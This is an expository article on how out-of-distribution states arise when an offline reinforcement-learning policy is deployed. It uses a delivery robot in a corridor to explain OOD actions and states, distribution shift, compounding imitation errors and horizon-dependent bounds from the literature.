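# How out-of-distribution states arise when an offline reinforcement-learning policy is deployed

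## What is an offline-trained policy, and when is a state outside its data?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions from a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting its rule. In the offline version, the actions were all taken earlier, usually under somebody else's control, and the new rule is put into use only after training ends. This is attractive where trial and error is expensive, as in robotics and education, or dangerous, as in driving and health care (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

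However, the trained policy may encounter situations in deployment that nobody recorded. To decide when that has happened, we first need to define some terms and then choose what counts as recorded.

### A robot in a corridor

In this invented example, a small delivery robot drives down a corridor. The robot's *state* is its distance from the centre line in centimetres, positive to the right and negative to the left. It hits a wall at 80 cm on either side. At each step it takes one of five *actions*: go straight, steer gently left or right (which shifts it 10 cm by the next step), or steer hard left or right (30 cm). The *reward* is a number that scores each step. The robot loses one point for every 10 cm it is off centre, and 100 points if it touches a wall, which also ends the trip. One trip is an *episode*, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, H, which is 50 here.

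*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. On a dry floor, gentle left from +20 always leads to +10. On a wet floor, it might do so 95 times in 100 and leave the robot at +20 the other five. For now the floor is dry. Textbooks call all of this, together with the probability of each starting state, a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Most textbooks also include a discount factor γ, a number at or just below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. The corridor example doesn't need discounting, so γ = 1.

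A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Each policy has a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which gives the total future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the policy always steers gently back towards the centre. From +20 the robot loses two points, then one, then none, so Q(+20, gentle left) is −3. Going straight first keeps the robot at +20 for another step and loses two more points, so Q(+20, straight) is −5. In realistic problems nobody can work out these numbers, so a neural network estimates them. Practitioners usually use "Q-function" to mean these estimates.

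The data come from 200 trips down the corridor, with a human driver steering the robot by joystick. The trips produced 10,000 records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), such as (+20, gentle left, −2, +10). Every trip began within 30 cm of the centre line. When the robot was off centre, the driver steered it gently back about half the time and otherwise let it run straight. Once it was on the line, the driver kept it there. The records therefore contain no offset beyond 30 cm and no hard turns.

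The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the dataset. It can be a mixture of many people or programs, and it may be unknown or bad at the task. For example, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) trains a policy on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. Each action is one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the behaviour policy is the clinicians who chose them.

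### Why the learner has to depart from the record

The simplest way to use such data is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. The policy inherits the driver's habits along with the driver's skill. Our driver spends two steps on average at each offset before correcting, so a trip from +20 loses about 6 points, while a policy that corrects at once loses 3. To lose only 3, a policy has to act differently from the driver. Levine and colleagues treat this as central to the subject, describing offline learning as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that the data do not show. The learner also cannot check its answers because, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, it does not know what an untaken action would have led to and cannot try one.

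A policy can differ from the driver while using only actions the driver took. The driver chose gentle left in half of the visits to +20. A policy that always chooses it there changes the frequency but stays inside the *support* of the behaviour policy, the set of actions to which that policy gives positive probability. Sometimes changing the frequencies is enough improvement. Levine and colleagues reproduce a small example in which the agent has to move along a line to a goal, but the recorded behaviour strongly prefers the wrong direction. A learner that must match the recorded frequencies fails, while one that only has to stay within the recorded actions finds the best route.

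At +30, gentle steering loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, while a hard left would put the robot on the centre line in one step and lose only 3. Hard left is the best action, but no record contains it. From the data alone, the learner cannot tell that hard left is good and that hard right, which lands the robot at +60, is terrible.

### Unfamiliar actions, unfamiliar states

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) action* is an action outside the support of the behaviour policy at a particular state (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*). The same action can therefore be OOD at one state and not at another. Gentle left is familiar at +20 but OOD at −20, where it points away from the centre line and the driver never used it. If a behaviour policy picks its actions uniformly at random, no action is OOD anywhere, and Levine and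 colleagues report that standard algorithms with no special protection can do very well on such data.

For *OOD states* the basic idea of Mao and colleagues is just as short: states that are not in the dataset. Their formal version describes a problem, which exists when there is some state s with

d_π(s) > 0 and d_D(s) = 0.

Here d_π is the density of states that the learned policy visits in the test environment, and d_D is the density of states in the dataset. The problem therefore depends on the policy and the environment as well as the data. An offset of +60 is outside the driver's records, but it causes no problem if the robot never reaches it. Because d_π is defined in the test environment, a state counts whether the robot reaches it through its own unfamiliar action, by chance or because someone pushes it.

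*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which an OOD state is one that the behaviour policy visits rarely, so its density is low but need not be zero. The density is discounted, d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s), so states met early in an episode weigh more. Suppose the driver once reached +40 by accident and left three records there. Under the strict definition +40 is now in the data, but under the looser one it is still OOD. The looser definition seems more useful to anyone about to switch the robot on, because three records show what followed three particular actions and very little about what the robot ought to do.

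Some authors use "out-of-distribution" in another sense. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves it for a mismatch between training and deployment conditions, which may lie in the starting states, observations, transition probabilities or rewards. If a cleaner waxes the corridor floor, the conditions have changed even if the robot is at the familiar position +10. Conversely, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a policy can meet states that are rare or absent in its data even when the environment has not changed.

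### "Not in the dataset" when states are continuous

The corridor example has so far used offsets in multiples of ten, but a real sensor returns readings like 12.3718. Even with ten thousand records, a new reading will almost never equal a recorded one. "Not in the dataset" is then no longer a useful test, because by that test the robot is out of distribution at nearly every step, including steps in the middle of the region where the driver spent most of the time.

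One solution is to treat d_D as a smooth density from which the records were sampled. But that density has to be estimated, and many convenient models err in the opposite direction. For example, a bell curve fitted to the driver's offsets gives positive density everywhere, even on the far side of the wall, so no state is ever OOD. In practice, people choose a measure of unfamiliarity and a cut-off. Suppose the largest recorded offset is 30.4 cm and the robot is now at 33 cm. The same state counts as familiar if the cut-off is 5 cm from the nearest record, but not if it is 1 cm.

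Wanjari measures the average distance from a state-action pair to its ten nearest recorded neighbours, and sets the cut-off so that only the closest 30 per cent of the dataset counts as safe. The other 70 per cent of the recorded data can be penalised as unfamiliar, with a penalty that starts at zero and grows with distance. Wanjari chose the 30 per cent figure through preliminary tuning.

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, instead estimate the log-density of pairs of an action and the state that follows it, and choose the cut-off using held-out validation data. They compare several kinds of density model and find that the likelihoods are on very different scales, so a cut-off chosen for one model can't be reused for another.

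Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. They add noise to a state, have the network reconstruct it, and flag the state as out-of-distribution if the reconstruction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. This threshold also flags some of the training states themselves, one in twenty if it is set at the 95th percentile.

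Wang and colleagues tested different cut-offs on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets and simulated tasks, many of which involve simple robots that run, hop or walk. A D4RL score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. On HalfCheetah, the running robot, they found that the best percentile for the cut-off depended on how varied the data was. A low cut-off worked better on data with a narrow range of behaviour, where a high one let unfamiliar samples through, but it threw out ordinary samples in more varied data, where a high cut-off did better.

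The choice of measure matters as much as the cut-off. The same group built a one-dimensional task much like the corridor, with positions from −10 to 10, steps of at most 1 and a reward that falls with distance from the middle. They compared their detector with three common alternatives. One alternative, which measures disagreement among an ensemble of learned models, often classified unfamiliar samples as familiar, even in this simple task.

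A state can also be graded by how far it lies outside the data, instead of being classed as inside or outside. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a box around the training states and grades any other state by its distance beyond the box, as a fraction of the box's half-width. In the corridor the box runs from −30 to +30, so an offset of +45 has grade 0.5 and +60 has grade 1. Grading shows differences of degree that a yes-or-no answer hides, but it misses gaps in the middle of the data. A state the driver never visited still counts as familiar if it lies inside the box. Any figure for how often a policy "goes out of distribution" depends on choices of this kind, and two such figures are comparable only if the choices match.

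### Harm in training and harm in deployment

Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states do their damage at different times, and discussions of offline learning often run the two together. The difference comes from the way the Q-function learns. For each record (s, a, r, s′), the usual algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by the current policy.

In the record (+30, gentle left, −3, +20), both states come from the dataset, but the next action, a′, comes from the policy. If the half-trained policy currently favours hard right at +20, a pair that is not in the dataset, the network has to extrapolate its value. Any resulting *extrapolation error* enters the target for +30 and then spreads to the estimates for other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would soon try hard right, and the result would help correct the estimate.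 Offline, nothing corrects it, and because training steers the policy towards actions with high estimated values, the policy favours actions whose values are overestimated.

The state +50 never appears in the same calculation. Both states in every target come from the records, so the algorithm does not evaluate the policy or the Q-function anywhere else. Levine and colleagues state that, for these algorithms, a shift in states affects performance at test time but not training. This is also why Mao and colleagues define OOD actions only at recorded states, since a strange action at +50 cannot make any target inaccurate.

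A robot can therefore have sound value estimates and still be unprepared for a state outside its data. Suppose training goes perfectly and the policy steers correctly at all seven recorded offsets, from −30 to +30. The policy will still output an action at +50, because a network gives an output for any input. It may continue the pattern and steer left, or it may drive into the wall. Nothing in training determined which, and checking the Q-function against the dataset would not reveal it.

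Model-based methods are an exception because they first learn a simulator from the records and then train the policy partly on simulated experience, which can include states outside the data. Tumay and colleagues warn that simulated runs can drift into OOD states when the data are sparse, as in their medical dataset, where most patients receive adequate support and records of insufficient treatment are rare.

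The two problems are also connected, because keeping a policy's actions close to the driver's limits how far the states it visits can differ from the driver's. Levine and colleagues give the standard bound: when the policies differ by at most ε, on a common measure of the distance between distributions, the states they visit differ by an amount of order ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,000, and they call the bound very loose in practice. It also assumes both policies run in the same environment, so it doesn't cover a waxed floor or a push. Staying close also has a drawback, since a policy that must stay near a poor driver will drive poorly.

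## Why are there three routes out of the data?

Mao and colleagues list three ways a deployed policy can reach a state outside its dataset. The policy may take an OOD action. The environment may be random, so an episode starts in a new state or a familiar action has a result that isn't in the dataset. An outside influence, such as wind or a person, may also push the agent.

Suppose the delivery robot is at +40, which is 10 cm beyond any position in the driver's records. It may have steered hard right from +10, which the driver never did. Somebody may have set it down at +40 at the start of the trip, or its wheels may have skidded on the way. Or a passer-by may have knocked it with a trolley.

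*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides the causes similarly, attributing changes in the visited states to a changed policy, changed transition probabilities or changed starting states. The lists agree because only a few things determine which states an episode visits. A short argument for discrete states shows how each of them can lead a policy to states outside the data.

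### What would keep a policy inside

Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole episode as a product:

p(episode) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Here d₀ is the probability of the starting state, π is the policy and T stands for the transition probabilities. The product is positive only if every factor is positive. So if an episode is possible in deployment but was impossible during data collection, the probability of at least one start, action or transition must have changed from zero to positive.

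Now suppose that none of them did:

- (a) Deployment starts only in states where data collection could have started.
- (b) In every state that the behaviour policy can reach, the learned policy takes only actions that the behaviour policy could take there.
- (c) The transition probabilities are the same as during data collection.

Then the learned policy can reach only states that the behaviour policy could have reached. By (a), the behaviour policy could have started in the same state. If it could have reached the state at some step, then by (b) it could also have taken the learned policy's next action there, and by (c) that action could have led to the same next state during collection. The same reasoning applies to each later step until the episode ends.

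A policy that always steers gently back to the centre line meets all three conditions on the dry floor. Starting from +30, it passes through +20 and +10 and stays at 0, all positions the driver visited.

Steering hard right from +10 breaks (b). Starting at +40 breaks (a), because no trip with the driver could have started there. The trolley breaks (c), because going straight from 0 can now end at +40, which was impossible when the driver was at the joystick.

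A broken premise makes an exit possible but not certain. For example, a hard left from +30 breaks (b) but puts the robot on the centre line, which the dataset covers best. Premise (c) is also stricter than necessary. It is enough that no transition that was impossible during collection has become possible. If a gentle turn on the wet floor failed 5 times in 100 during collection and now fails 20 times in 100, the transition probabilities have changed, but the robot only stays longer at offsets the driver could already reach.

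### Chance and the incomplete record

The skid is different because it doesn't break any of the three premises. Suppose there is a 1 in 20,000 chance at every step that the wheels slip and carry the robot an extra 40 cm to the right. The driver faced the same risk and could have ended up at +40, but never skidded. A dataset of 10,000 steps has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no skid. If the learned policy drives 1,000 trips, or 50,000 steps, the chance of at least one skid is about 92 per cent, and a skid from the centre line ends at +40.

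The argument above is about states the behaviour policy *could* have reached, while a dataset contains only the states it *did* reach. To get from one to the other we need a fourth premise:

- (d) The data contain every state that the behaviour policy could have reached.

With all four premises in place, the policy never meets a state that is absent from its data.

Either premise (a) or premise (d) can fail for starting points. If one trip in 500 begins at +40 because a cleaner's cart blocks the middle of the corridor, there is a 67 per cent chance that 200 recorded trips include no such start. Premise (a) still holds, but (d) fails. If the robot instead moves to a building where its charging dock stands at +40, (a) fails. Mao and colleagues put both cases under "stochastic environment", but they call for different remedies, because more trips with the driver in the old building would eventually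 record the blocked corridor but never the new dock.

When nothing is random, (d) is unnecessary. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call a dataset coherent if every next state in it, except final ones, also appears as a state in which somebody acted. Data recorded as whole episodes have this property. If the robot starts in a recorded state and takes only actions recorded in the state it is in, each action leads to the same recorded state as before, so the robot never leaves the record. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the starting state belongs to a coherent dataset. They also note that a single record is enough to show what an action does in a deterministic environment, while in a random one it may take infinitely many samples to recover the true probabilities.

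Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how much an incomplete record can cost. In their setting the states are discrete, the starts and transition probabilities stay the same, and the learner copies an expert wherever it has data. All of its expected loss then comes from episodes that reach states absent from the data. That loss is at most of the order of

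|S|H² / N,

where |S| is the number of states, H the horizon and N the number of recorded episodes. (If the expert acts at random, the bound gains a factor of log N.) Recording twice as many episodes halves the bound, and making episodes twice as long quadruples it. Without further knowledge of the environment, no learner can improve on |S|H²/N in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

This result is about imitation, but an offline reinforcement learner tries to do better than its data. It may therefore visit states with few records much more often than the expert did. Suppose the driver once steered gently right by mistake at +30 and reached +40. All four premises can then hold for a policy that makes the same turn every time it is at +30. Under that policy, the robot would keep returning to +40, where the driver left only one or two records. The premises rule out states with no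 data, but not the low-density states that Jiang and colleagues also call OOD.

When states are continuous, (d) has to mean that every reachable state lies close enough to a recorded one.

### What a limit on actions leaves open

Many offline methods keep the learned policy's actions close to those in the data. Even if this limit worked perfectly, it would guarantee only (b), not the other three premises. The robot could still start at a new dock, skid or meet a trolley. Jiang and colleagues make this criticism of methods that only suppress OOD actions, which they say can prevent the policy from straying but offer "little recourse" once the agent is in an OOD state.

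Even (b) is hard to secure without (d), because (b) applies in every state the driver could have reached, and a skid could have taken the driver to +40. With no records from +40, a learner cannot know what the driver would have done there, so it can enforce the limit only at recorded states.

*Streetwise Agents* (2024) points out that an outside process can disturb the transitions after deployment, however well the training covered the states. Recording more trips makes a skid less likely to lead somewhere new, but it doesn't help with a trolley if there were no trolleys in the corridor during the recording.

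Levine and colleagues nevertheless trace the shift mainly to the learned policy, which visits different states from the behaviour policy and is optimised for the highest return. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, likewise identify the difference between the two policies as the root of the problem. They repeat Mao and colleagues' three scenarios and call disturbances important in real applications, but leave them outside the scope of their method.

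This emphasis makes sense for most simulated benchmarks, where the same program produces the data and runs the test, so the transition probabilities are identical and the policy is the main thing that changes. The policy is also the only cause that training creates. But "shift" here includes changes in how often the policy visits familiar states. A policy that corrects at once spends less time at +20 than the driver did, which is a harmless shift. In a busy corridor, a cautious policy might leave its data more often because of other people than because of its own steering. The main cause depends on where the robot works, and we can't determine it from a benchmark without people.

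### Borderline cases

A slippery floor can belong to either of two routes. If the floor was sometimes wet while the driver was recording, slipping is a chance event in the environment, and the recorded data may happen to miss its rarer results. If the floor was always dry, a wet floor changes the transition probabilities and counts as a perturbation. The two can be distinguished by whether the same event could have happened during data collection. If it could, more data of the same kind would eventually include it. Even a person's push can be a chance event if people were already pushing the robot when the driver recorded the trips.

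Other papers use different categories. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing how policies cope with changed conditions, groups friction, gravity, wind and external pushes under "dynamic shift". *DARA* (2022) uses "dynamics shift" even for the gap between the true transition probabilities and those estimated from a finite sample. That gap exists in any random environment, even one whose dynamics haven't changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, treats poor coverage under unchanged dynamics as a problem with the data. So a method said to handle "dynamics shift" may have been built for failures of (c), of (d) or of both.

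Disturbed actions are harder to classify. To imitate perturbations, Mao and colleagues add random noise to the actions that a trained policy sends to a simulated robot. Suppose our policy chooses gentle left at +10 and the noise turns it into hard right. It seems better to count the noise as part of the environment, which makes this a failure of (c), because choosing gentle left at +10 used to lead to 0 and can now lead to +40. On this reading, (b) still holds even though the driver never took the executed action, because the policy chose correctly and no limit on its choices would have prevented the result.

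A faulty sensor produces another mixture. If the robot is at +10 and the sensor reads +50, the state is familiar but the policy's input is not. Mao and colleagues distinguish such errors from real OOD states. But the error can still lead to a real one. The policy may respond to the false +50 by steering hard left, twice if the fault persists, and end up at −50.

### When one route leads into another

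Suppose an outside event, a knock from the trolley, moves the robot from 0 to +40, where no record shows what to do. The network then makes two bad steering decisions. It happens to output gentle right at +40, then outputs hard right at +50, and the robot hits the wall at +80.

The policy may have satisfied (b) throughout, because (b) restricts its actions only in states the driver could have reached. On a dry floor with no skids, the driver could not have reached +40 or +50. A single push is therefore enough to remove the guarantee for later steps, even if nothing else goes wrong with the environment. Strictly speaking, the two turns aren't OOD actions, because that term applies only at recorded states.

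*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes the same sequence for agents that learn inside a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. An unfamiliar state causes prediction errors, which lead to poor actions, which lead to more unfamiliar states. The paper calls this a "catastrophic cycle", and it continues until the episode ends or the agent happens to re-enter a familiar state. If the robot drifts back to +30, the step-by-step argument applies again from there, as long as nobody pushes it again.

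Two causes can also act in the same step. A policy that keeps driving at +30 instead of correcting stays within the driver's states and actions. But a 40 cm skid now takes it to +70 instead of +40, 10 cm from the wall. The skid happens by chance, but the policy determines how close the car is to the wall when it starts.

Anyone investigating a crash has to find the first unfamiliar state and work out what put the robot there. In the trolley example, that state is +40. The last entry in the log is a hard right at +50, but a stricter limit on actions would not help there because the driver left no records at +50 on which to base it.

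## Why can one unfamiliar state end in catastrophic failure?

In the trolley example, the robot hit the wall after two bad steering decisions in unfamiliar states. Training does not determine the policy's output in such states, so the network could just as well have output gentle left at +40, returning the robot to a familiar position one step later. Mao and colleagues warn that such uncontrolled behaviour can carry an agent further from its data with every step.

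Whether uncontrolled behaviour ends in catastrophic failure depends on what the network outputs for states outside the training data and on whether the environment shrinks or enlarges the resulting errors.

### A corridor with a sloping floor

Suppose the corridor floor now slopes down from the centre line towards both walls, so that an offset grows by half at every step unless the robot steers against it. The floor is also slightly bumpy, and the robot can steer by any amount instead of choosing among five actions. If we measure the offset x in units of 30 cm, positive to the right, then the next offset is

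x′ = 1.5x + u + w.

Here u is the steering (negative means left) and w is a random bump of at most 0.5 in either direction. The walls are 80 cm from the centre, at about 2.67 and −2.67.

A new driver starts every trip somewhere between −1 and 1 and always steers with u = −x. The next offset is then 0.5x + w. Halving x leaves at most 0.5, and the bump adds at most another 0.5, so the robot always stays between −1 and 1. The data will contain no offset beyond 1 and no steering stronger than 1, however many trips the driver records.

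Suppose a learned policy copies this driver perfectly between −1 and 1. Outside that range the network has to extrapolate, and we'll assume it repeats the action from the nearest edge of the data, which is −1 on the right and +1 on the left. This never matters in normal running. But suppose something puts the robot at 1.8 and the floor is smooth from there on. The slope would carry it to 2.7, but the steering subtracts 1, so it arrives at 1.7. The next offsets are 1.55, 1.325 and 0.99, which brings the robot back into the range of the data.

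From 2.2, only 12 cm further out, the same policy takes the robot to 2.3, then 2.45, then 2.675, which is in the wall.

The dividing line is at 2, where the slope adds 1 and the steering removes 1. On either side, the robot's distance from this line grows by half at every step. A robot that starts at 2.001 moves less than 2 cm in its first ten steps, so it looks steady, but it hits the wall on the seventeenth.

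Bumps can move the robot across the line in either direction. An outward bump of 0.5 takes it from 1.8 to 2.2, and an inward one takes it from 2.2 back to 1.8. If all bumps between −0.5 and 0.5 are equally likely, a robot at 1.8 has about a 23 per cent chance of ending up in the wall. A long enough run of outward bumps can carry the robot into the wall from any offset beyond 1. The chance of hitting the wall is zero inside the data, tiny just outside it, and higher the farther out the robot starts.

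### What moves the dividing line

The line at 2 comes partly from an arbitrary assumption about how the network extrapolates. Here are three policies that all copy the driver perfectly between −1 and 1 but behave differently beyond 1 (and do the mirror image beyond −1):

| Steering beyond the data | Path from 1.8 on a smooth floor | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the driver's rule, u = −x | 0.9 | None |
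| Repeats the edge action, u = −1 | 1.7, 1.55, 1.325, 0.99 | 2 |
| Goes straight, u = 0 | 2.7 (wall) | 1, the edge of the data |

These policies act identically in every recorded state, so no test on the dataset can distinguish them, even though one recovers from any offset and another crashes after every offset.

The slope matters just as much. On a level floor, where x′ = x + u, the policy that repeats its edge action goes from 2.2 to 1.2 to 0.2 and is safe from anywhere in the corridor. It is also safe on a gentler slope that multiplies offsets by 1.2, because its dividing line there is at 5, far beyond the wall. The relevant dynamics can also include the robot's low-level controller. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) ties the growth of errors to that controller's gain, which determines how strongly the motors respond to a gap between the commanded and actual positions.

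### How mistakes add up over an episode

Ross and co-authors (2011) give the best-known calculation of the damage, which Levine and colleagues present as a warning. It covers imitation learning under favorable conditions, where every recorded state comes with the correct action. Suppose a trained policy chooses wrongly with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is H²ε plus a constant. If the policy instead trains on states it visits itself, again with the correct actions supplied, the bound falls to Hε plus a constant.

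H is squared because a mistake at any step can lead to mistakes at every later step. At each of the H steps, the policy has a probability ε of making a mistake that takes it out of the data. After that, ε no longer applies, because it was measured on recorded states. In the worst case, the policy then errs at every remaining step, of which there are at most H. Multiplying the H chances to leave by the probability ε and the H possible mistakes gives H²ε.

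For an episode of H = 1,000 steps and an error rate of ε = 1 in 10,000, H²ε is 100 mistakes and Hε is 0.1. A more exact sum for the worst case gives an average of about 48, since a policy that leaves familiar states does so halfway through the episode on average. That average can suggest that the policy makes a moderate number of mistakes in every episode, when in fact about 90 per cent of episodes have none and the rest, where the policy fails completely, have around 500 on average.

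The worst case assumes that the policy never returns to familiar states. If every departure lasted four steps, like the one from 1.8, the expected number of mistakes would be about 0.4 and would grow in proportion to H rather than H². Quadratic growth therefore applies to environments where a departure is permanent or lasts for much of the episode.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this example is somewhat beside the main subject of offline reinforcement learning because it is about imitation. An offline learner usually has no correct actions to copy and has to work out good ones from rewards. It also can't get the smaller bound, Hε, because someone would have to run the policy, collect the states it reaches and label them.

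*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with imitation on data from an expert who always acts optimally. The imitator's loss again comes entirely from states that are not in the dataset. Without some assumption about how to generalise to those states, an offline reinforcement learner has the same worst-case loss. Rewards help it choose among recorded actions, but the dataset contains no rewards for the missing states, so it too can only guess there.

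### When a longer episode costs nothing extra

The square turns out to be avoidable in some settings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied a learner that has n recorded episodes from a deterministic expert and a finite set Π of candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. The learner picks the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is how most people train imitators anyway. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

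8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon H does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded episodes, δ = 0.05 and one point awarded only for success, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R and the bound both grow with H, but only linearly.

The proof counts episodes in which the expert and learner disagree at least once, rather than individual mistakes. The two go through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one chooses the actions. The expert's episodes therefore provide evidence about that chance. An episode with any disagreement loses at most R in return.

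This is compatible with the older worst case of H²ε, in which the policy has a fresh chance ε of leaving the data at every step, so the share of episodes that go wrong grows with H. The newer bound from Foster and colleagues directly limits the share of episodes in which the policy leaves the expert's path. If a candidate policy's mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, longer recordings are more likely to contain a disagreement between it and the expert, and the learner will probably reject it unless its error rate per step is very low. If the mistakes are concentrated in a few episodes, the rate per step need not fall as episodes get longer, but only those few episodes are affected. The bound still allows an episode to lose its whole reward after the policy disagrees with the expert.

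When the conditions for these results fail, the horizon H matters again. If the learner needs a separate rule for every time step, the bound gains a factor of H. If the expert acts at random and every step earns reward, the number of episodes the learner needs can grow with the square of H. If none of the candidate policies matches the expert, the remaining mismatch can again be multiplied by RH.

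Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. They trained an expert on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and gave the imitator the same network architecture so that it could in principle match the expert exactly. They rescaled rewards to make results comparable across episode lengths, and found that the imitator's shortfall did not grow with longer episodes. The shortfall shrank slightly on the Atari game BeamRider but grew on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute that growth to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex for longer strings.

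Kumar and colleagues reach a similar result for tables of discrete states. When the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the imitator's loss is of the order of |S|H/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the horizon and N is the number of individual records. Since N records make up N/H episodes, this is |S| divided by the number of recorded episodes, so for a given number of episodes, it does not grow with the horizon.

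### When small errors grow

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly, which is practically impossible with continuous steering. If the driver steers −0.7 and the policy outputs −0.7001, that counts as a disagreement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right action on average but is not exactly right anywhere. With continuous actions, then, every policy disagrees with the expert at nearly every step, and the outcome depends on how fast these tiny differences grow.

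A policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Yet for every learning method, the family includes a problem where the error in deployment over H steps is at least of the order of 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's data, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as imitation, provided that the policy is smooth and either deterministic or equally noisy in every state.

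A simplified version of their argument uses two corridors that are identical along the centre line. Without steering, an offset x from that line grows by half at each step in the first corridor. In the second it also grows by half but flips to the opposite side. The driver always stays exactly on the centre line, so the recordings from the two corridors are the same. Steering of −1.5x cancels the offset in the first corridor but triples it in the second, and no steering rule of the form u = kx works in both. In the full construction, both systems would settle down if the learner did nothing, but trying to imitate the expert makes one of them unstable.

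When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on this construction, performance in deployment worsened while the validation loss, the error on held-out expert data, fell. Someone monitoring only that loss would have thought training was going well. Random control inputs did better than every learned policy.

They prove a harsher result for systems that are unstable without control, such as the sloping corridor. The factor is then 2^H, again up to a ceiling, and no choice of learning method or policy avoids it. However, the proof requires H to be at most ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of dimensions of the state, so an episode of 50 steps needs at least 37 dimensions. The corridor has only one, so the theorem does not cover it, and they note that several strategies can limit the growth in a one-dimensional unstable system.

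Better data can also prevent it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert's control makes disturbances die away, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, without the exponential factor. The corridor example suggests why. Suppose the driver had always started at exactly 0 on a smooth floor. The data would contain one state, 0, and one action, 0, and a policy that always goes straight would fit them perfectly. Under that policy, a nudge of 3 mm would put the robot in the wall within 14 steps. In the actual recordings, bumps forced the driver to make corrections at every offset between −1 and 1, so the copy halves the same nudge at each step.

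Another approach is to round the actions to a finite set, which makes exact matching possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies this approach and how to control the rounding error, which Simchowitz and colleagues warn can grow exponentially with the horizon.

A follow-up paper, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), derives the factor 2^H in a different setting, where its origin is easy to see. Suppose the robot is a distance δ from where the expert would be. In this setting, the environment can carry the full gap into the next step, and the policy, seeing a state that is off by δ, can choose an action that is also off by δ. The next gap is then 2δ, and it can double again at every step.

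Lazzati and colleagues prove that a policy can slow this down by acting on an older observation. An observation from k steps ago contains less accumulated error, and the worst-case factor falls to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 50 steps and a delay of 10, the factor is about 160,000 instead of 10^15. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that acted on the current observation succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and delayed policies succeeded 94 per cent of the time. Part of this gain comes from delayed policies being better at reproducing the pauses in human demonstrations, rather than from smaller errors.

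The remedy would fail on the sloping floor, where an offset grows even without a steering error. On average, the driver halves the offset at each step, so a policy that predicts the driver's steering from the previous offset learns to steer back by half that offset. If the robot's offset is steady, this steering exactly cancels the effect of the slope but doesn't return the robot to the centre. The effects of bumps therefore accumulate, and the robot eventually reaches offsets that the data doesn't cover.

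All of these theorems concern the worst case, so they do not establish how real tasks behave. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how disturbances grow or shrink in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and fitted the rate at which the disturbed run separated from the original. Goyal counted the disturbance at a state as growing or shrinking only if the fitted rate was statistically clear and implied at least a doubling or halving over the measured window.

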